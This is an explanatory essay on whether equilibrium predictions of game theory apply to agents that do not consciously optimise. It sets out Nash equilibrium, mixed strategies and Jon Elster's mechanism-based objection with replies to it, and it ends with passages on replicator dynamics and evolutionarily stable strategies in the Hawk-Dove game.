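# Do the equilibrium predictions of game theory hold for agents that do not consciously optimise?

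## What game theory predicts, and two ways of reading it

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others do, such as elections, arms races, auctions and wage talks. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its first general form in 1944, and economists, political scientists and biologists have since used it to predict the outcomes, called equilibria, at which such situations will settle. In the usual textbook account, players reach an equilibrium by working out what the others will do, knowing that the others are reasoning about them in the same way.

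Researchers apply game theory to many agents that do not consciously optimise. Animals do not work through payoff tables, many firms run on habit, and a simple trading program may only nudge its price up or down after each sale. To optimise consciously here means to compare options explicitly by their expected consequences before acting, whether or not the agent has any inner experience. Do the theory's equilibrium predictions hold for agents that do not do this? The social theorist Jon Elster objected that predictions for such agents explain nothing unless some real mechanism produces the result that reasoning would have produced. Weighing that objection first requires knowing exactly what the theory predicts.

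### The basic tools

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player does at every point where she might have to move. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, stress that the payoff must include everything that could influence the player's choice, including any concern for the others. For animals and plants, biologists use the expected number of surviving offspring as the payoff.

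The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. If both keep hunting the stag, each gets 2. A hunter who pursues the stag alone gets 0, and one who goes for a hare gets 1 whatever the other does. A best response is the strategy that yields the most given the others' choices, so each hunter's best response here is to hunt whatever the other is hunting.

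A dominated strategy is one that does worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, a player facing a cooperator earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperating is therefore dominated, so both players defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

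Neither strategy is dominated in the stag hunt, so predicting the outcome requires a different tool, the Nash equilibrium. This is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. "Both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare" qualify, because a hunter who switched alone would do worse in either case. A weakness of the definition is that it doesn't determine which of the two will occur.

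Some games have no equilibrium in which each player picks a single action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. The pursuer can work out any reason the fugitive finds for choosing a particular bridge, which gives the fugitive a reason to avoid it, so the reasoning never settles on one bridge. The solution is a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. In his doctoral thesis, *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

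When players move in turn, game theorists often use backward induction. They solve the game from the last move to the first and call the result a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose two people will play a prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times. In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round 99, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning leads them to defect in every earlier round. Backward induction also rules out empty threats. A shopkeeper's threat to ruin himself in a price war may deter a rival in a Nash equilibrium, but not in a subgame-perfect one, because once the rival has opened shop, the shopkeeper would do better to accept the competition.

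The backward induction argument requires a known last round. If the players think another round is always possible, backward induction has no last round to start from, and the folk theorem applies instead. It states that if the players care enough about the future, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them is an equilibrium, including steady cooperation. The choice of solution concept is also open to dispute in games with a sequence of moves. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, thought it easy to name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium for games in which one player's move may reveal something to the others.

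A correlated equilibrium is a joint pattern of play in which each player, told only their own part, gains nothing by departing from it. A traffic light produces one, because the driver who sees green does best to go and the driver who sees red does best to stop, although neither sees the other's signal. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but some correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria, so predicting a correlated equilibrium is a weaker claim than predicting a Nash equilibrium.

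The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they get without agreement. Suppose two people who value money in proportion to its amount can share 100 pounds, and that if the talks fail one of them has 20 pounds from elsewhere and the other has nothing. If the person with the 20 pounds takes x, the product is (x − 20)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 60. Each ends up 40 pounds better off than without a deal. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) recounts that Nash wrote down four conditions that a reasonable division should meet and showed that only this solution meets them all. The division should waste nothing, treat parties in identical positions identically, stay the same if one rescales a party's payoffs, and stay the same if one removes options that the parties would not have chosen. The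 last condition is the hardest to defend, but the solution has some independent support. If two players make offers in turn, with a small risk after each refusal that talks collapse for good, backward induction gives a division that approaches Nash's as the risk shrinks.

### An example that defeats intuition

In ordinary matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium each player shows heads half the time, as most people would guess. In an unequal version, the row player gets 3 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails, and 0 otherwise. The column player gets 1 if the coins differ and 0 otherwise. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

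| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row shows tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No cell is an equilibrium, so any equilibrium has to involve mixing. From heads-heads, the column player would switch to tails, then the row player would follow to tails, then the column player would go back to heads, and the row player would follow again, returning them to heads-heads.

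Let q be the probability that the column player shows heads. The row player then earns 3q on average from heads and 1 − q from tails. She will mix only if these are equal, since otherwise she would always play the better one. Setting 3q = 1 − q gives q = 1/4. Let p be the probability that the row player shows heads. The column player wins when the coins differ, so he earns 1 − p on average from heads and p from tails. These are equal at p = 1/2. So in equilibrium the row player mixes 50:50, as in the ordinary game, and the column player shows heads a quarter of the time.

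Only the row player's payoffs differ from those of the ordinary game, yet oddly, only the column player's behaviour changes. If the prize for a double heads were 99, the row player would still show heads half the time, while the column player would show heads once in a hundred. Each player's mix has to make the opponent's two actions equally good for the opponent, so it depends on the opponent's payoffs.

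People would not find these numbers by introspection. A person in the row player's seat sees that heads can pay 3 and tails at most 1, and feels drawn to heads. But if she shows heads three times out of four, the column player's best response is to show tails every time, which cuts her average payoff from 3/4 to 1/4. Against the equilibrium column player, both actions and any mixture of them earn her 3/4, so her own payoffs give her no reason to choose 50:50. Her only reason to do so is how he would respond if she deviated, and to calculate that she must use his payoffs and ignore her own.

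That indifference has long bothered theorists, because a player who does equally well with any mixture seems to have no reason to randomise at all, let alone in the right proportions. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, following the economist Ariel Rubinstein, argue that poker players' randomised bluffs and tennis players' randomised serves do not resolve this problem. A poker player who always bluffed would soon become predictable and lose money, so she is not indifferent between always bluffing and mixing. How serious the problem is depends on how one interprets the equilibrium.

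### Conclusion of an argument, or resting point of a population

Nash's thesis gives two interpretations of equilibrium. In one, a few players meet once, and Nash looks for a "rational" prediction of what they will do. He says this prediction should be unique, the players should be able to deduce it, and knowing it should not lead any of them to act against it. Only equilibria meet the last condition. In matching pennies, for example, a prediction that the row player is certain to show heads fails. The column player would deduce it and show tails, and the row player, foreseeing that, would show tails too.

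The rational reading requires players to know the whole game, trust one another's rationality and expect the same solution. Nash himself called it "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". Eric van Damme, in the seminar by Kuhn and colleagues, points out that the argument also needs a unique solution, which the stag hunt lacks, so two perfectly rational hunters may expect different equilibria and fail to coordinate. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, stated sufficient conditions for equilibrium in terms of what players know and believe about the game and about each other. They also made mixed strategies easier to accept by treating them as other people's guesses about what a player will do. On their account the column player need not randomise, and the 1/4 is the probability the row player assigns to the column player showing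 heads.

He called the other reading "mass action", and it starts from a denial. It is unnecessary, he wrote, to assume that participants know the structure of the game or have "the ability and inclination to go through any complex reasoning processes". The argument then takes a few short steps:

1. For each position in the game there is a population of participants. Each playing of the game draws one participant at random from every population.
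2. Each action has a stable frequency of use in its population. These frequencies are formally the same thing as a mixed strategy.
3. Participants gather experience of how well the various actions pay, and so come to know the average payoff of each action against the others' current behaviour.
4. Knowing this, they use only actions with the highest average payoff.
5. So every action still in use is a best response to the frequencies in the other populations, which is just what it takes for the frequencies to form a Nash equilibrium.

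This reading largely removes the puzzle about indifference. In the unequal pennies game, a quarter of the column players may always show heads while the rest always show tails. The 1/4 then describes the population, and no individual randomises or calculates a probability. Nash allowed that groups of interests in economics or international politics may be playing a game "without being aware of it". He expected only approximate equilibrium in practice, because information is imperfect and frequencies drift.

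Harold Kuhn notes in the seminar that neither interpretation appears in any of Nash's publications. *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), the article Nash drew from the thesis, presents the mathematics without them. Textbooks adopted the rational interpretation, and biologists later arrived at the population interpretation independently. The economist Ken Binmore calls the first "eductive", for equilibrium as the product of reasoning, and the second "evolutive", for equilibrium as the product of adjustment over time.

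The evolutive reading offers a way to keep the predictions without assuming conscious optimisation, but Nash's argument has a gap in step 2. He assumes that the frequencies are stable and shows that stable frequencies must be equilibrium frequencies, but he does not show that they will ever become stable. In the pennies game, too many heads among the column players would draw row players towards heads, which would push column players towards tails, which would pull row players back to tails, and so on. Whether this cycle settles at 1/2 and 1/4 or continues forever depends on how the agents adjust, so the evolutive defence of equilibrium does too. They might follow the replicator dynamics, an equation in which a strategy's share of a population grows at the rate by which its payoff exceeds the average. Or they might learn to keep their regret low, where regret is how much more they would have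 earned by having played another way in the past.

### Five predictions to test

"Equilibrium" bundles together several claims, and an agent may bear out one and not another. The evidence bears on five of them.

1. Dominated strategies disappear. In a single prisoner's dilemma, everyone ends up defecting. This is the least demanding prediction, because a player who reasons needs to know only her own payoffs and a player who learns sees the same action come out ahead whatever the others do.
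2. Mixing frequencies match the equilibrium. In the unequal pennies game the row players show heads half the time and the column players a quarter of the time. Since intuition points elsewhere, agents are unlikely to hit both numbers by accident.
3. Repeated play settles at an equilibrium. Behaviour stops drifting, and where it stops nobody could gain by changing alone. In the stag hunt this permits either outcome, so the prediction can be true and still not say much.
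4. Players follow backward induction. They defect from the first round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length and ignore empty threats. When Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had two people play 100 rounds, the pair did not constantly defect, as Kuhn and colleagues report. Experience may be a poor substitute for reasoning here, since a population learns little about positions that it seldom reaches.
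5. Bargains divide as the theory says. In the example above the parties split the 100 pounds 60 to 40, and the wording of the offers makes no difference.

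## Elster's objection and the replies to it

Jon Elster began as an advocate of game theory. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), he urged Marxists to give up functional explanation, which accounts for a practice by its useful effects, and to draw on game theory instead. Émile Durkheim, for example, had explained religious rituals by the social solidarity they promote. Elster objected that such explanations identify no process by which the solidarity would keep the rituals going. A biologist who explains the heart by its pumping of blood can cite natural selection, but social scientists usually have no comparable process to cite.

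A quarter of a century later, he made much the same complaint about game theory. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster (2007) writes that rational-choice theory, which includes game theory, explains less than he used to think. He asks whether real people act on the calculations that fill the mathematical appendices of leading journals, and answers "I do not think so." He was blunter after the financial crisis. In *Excessive Ambitions*, Elster (2009) argued that the standard economic models are presented as more precise than they are, and that the various attempts to save them by calling agents rational in an "as if" sense "all fail". He never rejected game theory wholesale, and still thought that it had clarified the structure of social interaction far more than earlier centuries had managed, but he doubted whether it explains what particular agents do.

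Elster's doubt rests on three assumptions that he thinks real agents often fail to meet: that they consciously evaluate their options, that they judge by consistent criteria, and that they have clear goals. He makes these points in different places, and this list summarises them.

### Conscious evaluation

Elster defines an action as rational if it is the best means to the agent's ends given her beliefs, if the evidence supports those beliefs, and if she has gathered a sensible amount of evidence. Her desires and beliefs must also cause the action, so someone who does the right thing by luck has not acted rationally. His example is a walker who sees a shape on the path that may be a stick or a snake. Someone who calculated carefully would run away at once, because stopping to look could be fatal, but people run before they have calculated anything. Elster says the flight "mimics rationality"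 and declines to call it rational.

Elster accuses the sociologist Max Weber of missing this distinction. Weber proposed to study a stock exchange panic by first working out what people would have done without emotion, then attributing any difference to emotion. But two errors can cancel out. Both smokers and non-smokers overestimate the dangers of smoking, and smokers also play the dangers down for their own comfort. If these two biases offset each other exactly, a smoker's belief would be accurate but not rational.

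So part of the objection is true by definition, and a bee that behaved exactly as an equilibrium predicts would not be a counterexample to it. Elster would say that something other than rational choice explains the bee's behaviour. He denies that a good match between behaviour and theory shows, by itself, why the behaviour occurs.

Game theory requires conscious evaluation at the step where a player works out what the others will do. Elster allows that theorists can predict play of an equilibrium if there is only one and if the payoffs and everyone's rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. How much a player needs to know about the others varies greatly from game to game. If two cars may collide and hurt both drivers, each driver does best to take care whatever the other does, so she needs to know only her own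 risks. If a car may hit a pedestrian, the driver will not be harmed and does best to be careless whatever the pedestrian does. The pedestrian has no dominant strategy, because he should take care only if the driver is careless. He therefore has to consider the situation from the driver's point of view before he can decide.

Some predictions need many such steps. Theorists may delete one dominated strategy, then another that is dominated only once the first is gone, and so on. Each deletion depends on the other players having made the earlier ones. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *game theory too much and too little* lists this procedure and backward induction among the arguments that seem to require shared information and "heroic feats of calculation".

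Elster has made two objections to backward induction, and only the second bears on agents that do not reason. In 1993 he argued that its logic is faulty. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger replied in *Opinion 70* that the same argument would rule out every proof by contradiction. Elster's 2007 book makes the simpler objection that people may be able to reason back from the last move but not do so unless prompted. Zeilberger's reply does not answer this, because a valid proof establishes what follows from the players' rationality, while whether any player goes through the proof is an empirical question.

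### Consistent criteria

Payoffs are numbers that represent preferences, but some preferences cannot be represented this way. Suppose a shopper prefers one apple to another whenever it is better on at least two of price, taste and how long it keeps. Apple A beats B on price and taste, B beats C on price and keeping, and C beats A on taste and keeping. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. Elster adds that a trader could ruin her by charging a small sum each time she swaps an apple for one she prefers.

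A consistent ranking is enough for dominated strategies, but mixed strategies also depend on the sizes of the gaps between payoffs, which a ranking does not contain. The payoffs 3, 1, 0 and 9, 1, 0 have the same ranking, yet in the unequal pennies game, replacing the row player's 3 with a 9 would cut the column player's equilibrium share of heads from a quarter to a tenth.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern found a way to measure the gaps through choices between lotteries. The best outcome gets the value 1 and the worst gets 0. If a player is indifferent between 60 pounds for certain and a 75 percent chance of 100 pounds, otherwise nothing, then 60 pounds gets the value 0.75. For the method to work, her choices between lotteries must be consistent too. In particular, if she prefers a sure prize to a risky chance of a bigger one, she should still prefer the smaller prize when the chances of both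 prizes shrink in the same proportion. According to Elster, people routinely violate this rule because they give extra weight to certainty. Different lotteries then give different values for the same outcome, so the theory has no single mixing frequency to predict.

Preferences may also depend on things that ought to be irrelevant. People typically want two to four times as much to sell a good they own as they would have paid to buy it, so a sale changes the payoffs of the buyer and seller. Pollsters get very different answers to "Do you favour A?" and "Do you favour A if the alternative is B?", even when everyone can see that B is the only alternative. If wording affects opinion polls that much, it may well affect bargaining too, contrary to the prediction that the wording of offers makes no difference.

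### Clear goals

Elster does not require goals to be selfish or lasting. A person who prefers A to B only while she is angry or drunk acts rationally if she chooses A at that moment. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, identifies a distinction in Elster's earlier books between a thin theory of rationality, which takes preferences and options as given, and a broad theory, which asks whether the beliefs and preferences are themselves rational. On the thin theory, unusual or short-lived goals do not make an agent irrational. They do make her harder to predict, because an observer who does not know her goals cannot tell which game she is playing.

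Elster gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma played for money. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1.5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose that each player values the other's money half as much as her own. Her payoffs change as follows.

| What the player values | Her choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money only | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
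| Own money only | Defect | 4 | 1.5 |
| Own money plus half the other's | Cooperate | 4.5 | 2 |
| Own money plus half the other's | Defect | 4 | 2.25 |

With the second set of values, cooperating is the best response to a cooperator and defecting is the best response to a defector. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt with two equilibria, although the monetary payoffs are unchanged. Scholars have modelled the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union as a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game of chicken, and which model applies depends on what the two governments wanted.

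Sometimes an agent has no settled goal. A buyer compares two cars that differ in price, comfort and speed, and cannot say which she prefers. If she were indifferent, a five-cent discount on one would make her choose it. Elster thinks it almost never would, and concludes that her preferences are incomplete, meaning that there is no answer to which car is better for her.

Goals can also shift with each choice. Elster imagines a man who always wants more of whichever of two goods he currently has less of. He starts with 1/2 of one good and 3/2 of the other, then accepts 3/4 and 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then 3/8 and 1/4, and so on. Each exchange gives him more of the good he had less of, but his holdings of both shrink towards zero. Whether a point is a Nash equilibrium depends on what each player could gain by leaving it, and what counts as a gain for this man changes with what he holds.

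Elster thinks the deeper difficulty is that social scientists have little idea how goals form. A person who is threatened may become frightened or angry, and observers can often tell which only afterwards. The same is true of an insulting offer, which can change what the other side wants from a negotiation.

### No prediction, or a false one

The theory has problems besides agents who fail these assumptions. It can be indeterminate, meaning that it makes no unique prediction, or inadequate, meaning that it makes one but people do something else. Elster distinguishes the two failures because they need different remedies.

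Elster's standard case of indeterminacy is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If one is going to swerve, the other does best to drive straight, so there are two equilibria, and a different driver swerves in each. Like the two hunters, perfectly rational drivers cannot tell which equilibrium to expect. One driver might visibly put on a blindfold to force the other to swerve, but the other can do the same, and they are then still playing Chicken, with blindfolds on.

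Elster describes an experiment that is an example of inadequacy. Subjects heard 35 seconds of very unpleasant noise. They also heard the same 35 seconds followed by another 15 in which the noise gradually faded but remained unpleasant. When they had to choose one of the two to hear again, they chose the longer, although a rational agent would clearly choose the shorter.

Better reasoning might remove inadequacy but not indeterminacy, since the drivers in Chicken already reason perfectly. People often resolve indeterminacy by using some detail that the payoffs leave out. For example, if the members of a group must each write down a whole number from 1 upwards, and win a reward only if all the numbers match, they write 1. Habit or history could similarly determine which equilibrium is reached by agents that do not reason at all, and in that respect the evolutive reading of equilibrium has an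 advantage over the eductive one.

But modellers have to demonstrate this advantage case by case. Elster complains that many modellers stop once they have shown that some behaviour is an equilibrium. He says they do not explain why this equilibrium arose rather than another, and rarely ask whether conditions stay stable long enough for any equilibrium to form. His complaint applies as much to models of adapting populations as to models of rational players.

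### When "as if" is good enough

An economist can accept that agents may lack conscious evaluation, consistent criteria and clear goals, and still defend the predictions. This defence, called as-if rationality, holds that agents nonetheless behave as if they had all three, so a model of maximisers is a good model of their behaviour whatever goes on inside them.

Elster replies that saying agents act "as if" they were rational explains nothing, with two exceptions. One is when some mechanism produces, without anyone intending it, the result that a perfectly rational agent would have calculated. He grants that reinforcement learning, in which agents repeat whatever has been rewarded, sometimes does this, but at other times it leads to systematic departures from rationality. Selection may also do it, at least roughly, if agents adjust faster than their environment changes. He knows of no such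 mechanism for situations that occur only once or change rapidly.

The other exception is extraordinarily accurate prediction. Newton's contemporaries could not understand how the sun could pull on the earth across empty space, but they accepted his theory because its predictions were right to many decimal places. Elster thinks that no theory in social science is nearly as accurate. As evidence, he cites the schools of economists that have disagreed radically for decades about the causes of high unemployment in Europe.

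This second part of his case is the weaker one. Economists who disagree about unemployment are arguing about whole economies, in which thousands of things vary at once. Their disagreement is weak evidence about how well an equilibrium predicts the play of two people in a game with known payoffs. Elster also does not require evolutionary biology to make predictions accurate to many decimal places. He accepts its explanations because they come with a mechanism, so his objection has to rest mainly on the argument about mechanisms.

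Elster's favourite illustration of a mechanism that works comes from Eilert Sundt, a Norwegian minister and sociologist who learned of Darwin's theory on a visit to England in 1862 and applied it to boat building. Sundt observed that even a skilled builder never makes two boats exactly alike. Seamen notice that one handles a little better and recommend copying it. The next builder copies it, again imperfectly, and the boats improve until any further small change would do more harm than good. If builders copied perfectly, the boats would stop improving.

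The boats show how much design can arise without a designer, but they are an easier case than a game. The seamen evaluate the boats, even if none of them could calculate the best shape for a hull. The process also stops at the best boat that small changes can reach, which may be worse than a very different boat. Most importantly, the players in the pennies game respond to one another, while the sea does not respond to the boats, so a process that reliably finds a good hull might never settle in the game.

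The mechanism economists most often invoke is competition between firms, which Armen Alchian first compared to natural selection in 1950. Elster considers two versions of the idea. In the simpler one, every firm tries to raise its profits by copying rivals and trying new methods, mostly in small steps. A firm that finds a cheaper method can undersell the others, which must then adopt the method or go bankrupt. In the more elaborate version, which Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed, firms do not try to maximise anything. They keep their routines while profits are satisfactory and look for new ones when profits fall too low. If all firms reinvest a fixed share of their profits, those that happen to find better routines grow faster, and these routines come to dominate the industry.

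Elster doubts that either version yields maximisers, mainly because modern firms face such rapid change that one adjusting step by step would always be behind. Large corporations can also use their political influence to reshape the environment that is supposed to select them. Selection may have worked better when firms were small and competition was ruthless, but he says that we do not know. He measures neither how fast inefficient firms disappear nor how fast their environment changes, so his verdict on modern markets is only a plausible conjecture.

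Elster's other reason does not depend on any rates. Bankruptcy removes firms that do badly, so the survivors are more efficient on average, but it does not follow that they are maximising. Elster calls the distance between the two "a vast step". Elections likewise remove politicians who do not care about winning, but the survivors include reformers, who want to win in order to carry out a policy, as well as opportunists, who want only to win. And no selection process removes people who choose badly when they pick a career, go to church or buy groceries.

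### The replies

Many users of the theory would reply that they never made the claim Elster attacks. Duck of Minerva's *rational choice agency and structure* (2013) calls it a common mistake to think that rational-choice models treat behaviour as the outcome of careful, conscious choice. Gintis (2005) argues that even after the awkward results of laboratory experiments, theorists can keep one basic principle of economics and model individual choice as the maximisation of some objective, subject to limits on what people know and have.

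This removes the demand for conscious evaluation, but the modeller now has to find out what the objective is. The demand for consistent criteria remains, since inconsistent choices do not maximise any objective. If the modeller infers the objective from the choices he wants to explain, he has described those choices but not yet predicted any others. Similarly, Elster says that modellers who simply stipulate a utility function can prove that a rational consumer might behave in a certain way, but prove nothing about the world.

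The best-known defence of as-if reasoning is Milton Friedman's, from a 1953 essay. His example is an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he knew the laws of physics and could solve the equations in his head. Nobody believes he does this, but the assumption predicts his shots very well. As Elster summarises the argument, asking whether the assumption is true misses the point.

Friedman did, however, give a reason for expecting the assumption to work. He wrote that players who could not reach roughly the right result by some means or other would not be expert players. This reflects a familiar mechanism of practice and selection. The billiards player has practised thousands of shots on tables where the physics never changes and has seen the outcome of each within seconds, while people who failed to improve did not become experts. The example thus satisfies Elster's own condition,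 so it cannot support as-if reasoning where that condition fails. A government deciding whether to go to war has had no such practice, and its opponent, unlike a billiard ball, can study its behaviour and adapt.

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued that rational-choice theory explains best where the environment leaves agents little choice, and that the explanation then lies in the constraints rather than in the agents' psychology. A firm in a competitive market must keep its costs down or close, whatever its managers think, whereas a consumer can spend foolishly all her life. This would explain why economists have had more success with firms than with consumers.

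They defend the theory for agents under tight constraints but give it up where constraints are loose, because behaviour there depends on psychology. Even a tight constraint works only through some process that removes or corrects those who ignore it, and that process takes time. Their reasoning is therefore close to Elster's, but they disagree with him about how much of social life is like a competitive market. Elster believes that choice generally explains more than constraints and selection do, though he admits that he cannot prove this intuition.

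In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, Philip Pettit (2000) argues that Elster's early complaint about functional explanation also applies to rational choice theory, which Elster then preferred. Economists, he observes, explain behaviour by assuming that people are mostly self-interested. Yet in ordinary life people give one another different reasons, such as loyalty, fairness and past promises, and they rely on these reasons successfully. If people are not actually making self-interested calculations, then rational-choice theorists also have an empty box where the mechanism should be. Pettit concludes that functional explanation and rational choice "are going to sink or swim together".

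Pettit thinks that such explanations can succeed, because one can explain why a pattern of behaviour is resilient without explaining how it arose or what sustains it from day to day. In his account, people act out of habit or decency as long as this does not harm their own interests too much. When the harm becomes serious, they start to calculate and change their behaviour. Pettit compares this to a ball that rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts. The posts neither touch the ball nor make it roll, but they would keep it on its path if a gust of wind pushed it sideways.

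Pettit's defence concedes that rational choice does not explain where the behaviour came from. It also makes the theory easier to test, since a researcher can disturb the pattern and see whether self-interest restores it. But the defence covers only some of the agents that do not consciously optimise, namely people who could calculate and usually do not bother. An insect or a simple trading program cannot fall back on calculating its interests, so its behaviour will be resilient only if something else, such as selection, corrects departures from the pattern. Pettit finds it very implausible that selection mechanisms are available for social explanation in general.

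Robert Aumann, whose work with Brandenburger derived equilibrium from what players know and believe, also offered a defence that covers more kinds of agent. In *Rule-Rationality versus Act-Rationality* (2008), he suggested that people follow rules that do well on average over the situations in which they usually apply them, rather than choosing the best act on each occasion. Learning or evolution can produce such rules, and nobody needs to understand why they work. A rule such as "refuse insulting offers" may benefit people in ordinary life, where others learn how they behave, but lose them money in a laboratory where nobody will find out.

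Aumann therefore gives up the prediction for single acts in unusual situations that occur once, which is where Elster says it fails. They disagree mainly about whether to call what remains rationality. Under Aumann's version, a theorist can excuse almost any mistake as a good rule applied outside its proper range, unless he states that range in advance. Elster reports such a dispute, in which critics of laboratory experiments said that subjects were mechanically carrying over habits from everyday life. The experimenters answered that the same subjects adjust their behaviour quite finely when the incentives change, which is hard to reconcile with a rule applied blindly.

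### What would count for or against Elster

Everyone who defends "as if" explanations in this debate offers a mechanism to support them. Friedman relies on practice, Satz and Ferejohn on constraints, Pettit on calculation held in reserve, and Aumann on learning and evolution. Elster has therefore won the argument that such explanations need a mechanism. How often one can be found is an empirical question, and a defender of equilibrium has to begin by naming the specific mechanism, because "evolution" and "the market" are too vague. For example, firms that constantly look for higher profits and firms that look only in a crisis may both face competition but can reach different outcomes.

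The speed of the process matters as much as its direction, and researchers can measure it by changing a payoff and timing the response. For example, they could raise the row player's prize in the unequal pennies game and see how soon the column players show fewer heads. Players who reason their way to equilibrium could switch at once, but players who adapt need time. If the prize changes again before they have caught up, the equilibrium will be a poor description of their play, even if they learn well.

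A process that eliminates dominated strategies may still produce the wrong mixing frequencies, or may never settle. A defender who shows only that agents improve has therefore not shown that they reach an equilibrium.

Elster accepts that selection can work in a stable environment, so animals that play an equilibrium there are not evidence against him. It would count against him if agents that cannot evaluate their options played the equilibrium of a game that was new both to them and to whatever process had shaped them, or if economists found fast and reliable selection in the modern markets where he doubts that it exists. His case is stronger if adapting agents settle somewhere other than an equilibrium, or if they move further from equilibrium as their surroundings change faster.

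## Theorems on selection and imitation

Nash showed that stable frequencies in a population must be equilibrium frequencies, but not that frequencies ever become stable. Evolutionary game theory studies whether they do by adding a rule that strategies that earn more become more common. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes populations in which each player simply has a strategy, and successful strategies spread by learning, copying, inheritance or infection. Because no player has to compare options, theorems about such populations show how far equilibrium predictions hold without any conscious evaluation.

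### Hawks and doves

The best-known rule of change is the replicator equation. If xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is what that strategy earns on average, and f̄ is the average over the whole population, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

The equation assumes a very large population whose members meet at random.

The standard example is Hawk-Dove. Two animals compete for a prize worth 4. Doves share the prize with each other and give way to hawks. Two hawks fight until one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury worth −6, so each hawk's expected payoff is (4 − 6)/2 = −1.

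| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | −1 | 4 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 2 |

If hawks are a share x of the population, a hawk earns −x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − 5x on average, and a dove earns 2(1 − x) = 2 − 2x. The hawks' lead over the doves is 2 − 3x. Their lead over the population average is smaller by a factor of 1 − x, because the average includes the hawks themselves. The replicator equation becomes

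dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3x)

When a tenth of the animals are hawks, hawks earn 3.5 and doves 1.8, so hawks spread. When nine tenths are hawks, hawks earn −0.5 and doves 0.2, so hawks decline. From any mixed start the population settles at two thirds hawks, where both types earn 2/3. These proportions match the game's mixed-strategy equilibrium.

Copying leads to the same equation. Suppose that people meet at random, compare the payoffs their strategies have earned, and switch to the better strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Hawks and doves then meet at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), while the size of 2 − 3x determines how many switch and its sign determines the direction.

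Near the resting point, any deviation halves in roughly one unit of time. If the prize or the cost of injury changes much faster than that, the population will always lag behind the resting point, as Elster warned.

Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, credits a different approach to John Maynard Smith and G. R. Price, who asked in 1973 which strategies could resist a small group of mutants that behaved differently. A strategy p is evolutionarily stable if every other strategy q meets one of two conditions. Either q earns less than p against p, or the two earn the same against p and q earns less than p against q. The second condition matters because rare mutants mostly meet the established type. If they do as well as the established type in those meetings, the occasional meetings with other mutants decide whether the mutants spread.

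Playing hawk with probability 2/3 passes this test. Every strategy earns 2/3 against it, so the second condition applies. The mixed strategy earns −2/3 against a pure hawk, where another hawk would earn −1, and 10/3 against a pure dove, where another dove would earn 2. An evolutionarily stable strategy is always a Nash equilibrium strategy, and under the replicator equation a population returns to it after any small disturbance.

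### What selection guarantees

Hofbauer and Sigmund set out several general links between the replicator equation and Nash equilibrium. The first is that a resting point, where the strategies' shares of the population no longer change, must be a Nash equilibrium if it withstands small disturbances. All strategies in use at a resting point earn the same, since otherwise the better ones would still be growing. If the point were not a Nash equilibrium, some unused strategy would earn more, and once a few players took it up, it would spread and the population would move away.

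The argument depends on the disturbance. A population of only doves is at rest, even though any hawk would do well there, because copying can spread only what somebody already does. Such a population eventually changes because copies are imperfect, which is also why Sundt's boats improved.

A similar argument shows that if a population starts with every strategy present and eventually settles, it settles at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose it settled at a point where some strategy earned more than the average. That strategy would also earn more than the average whenever the population was near that point, so its share would keep growing at or above some fixed percentage rate, and the population could not have settled there.

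An equilibrium is strict if any player would do worse by being the only one to change strategy. If nearly everyone plays a strict equilibrium, payoffs are close to what they would be if everyone did, so the alternatives still earn less and die out. Strict equilibria, including both equilibria of the stag hunt, are therefore stable.

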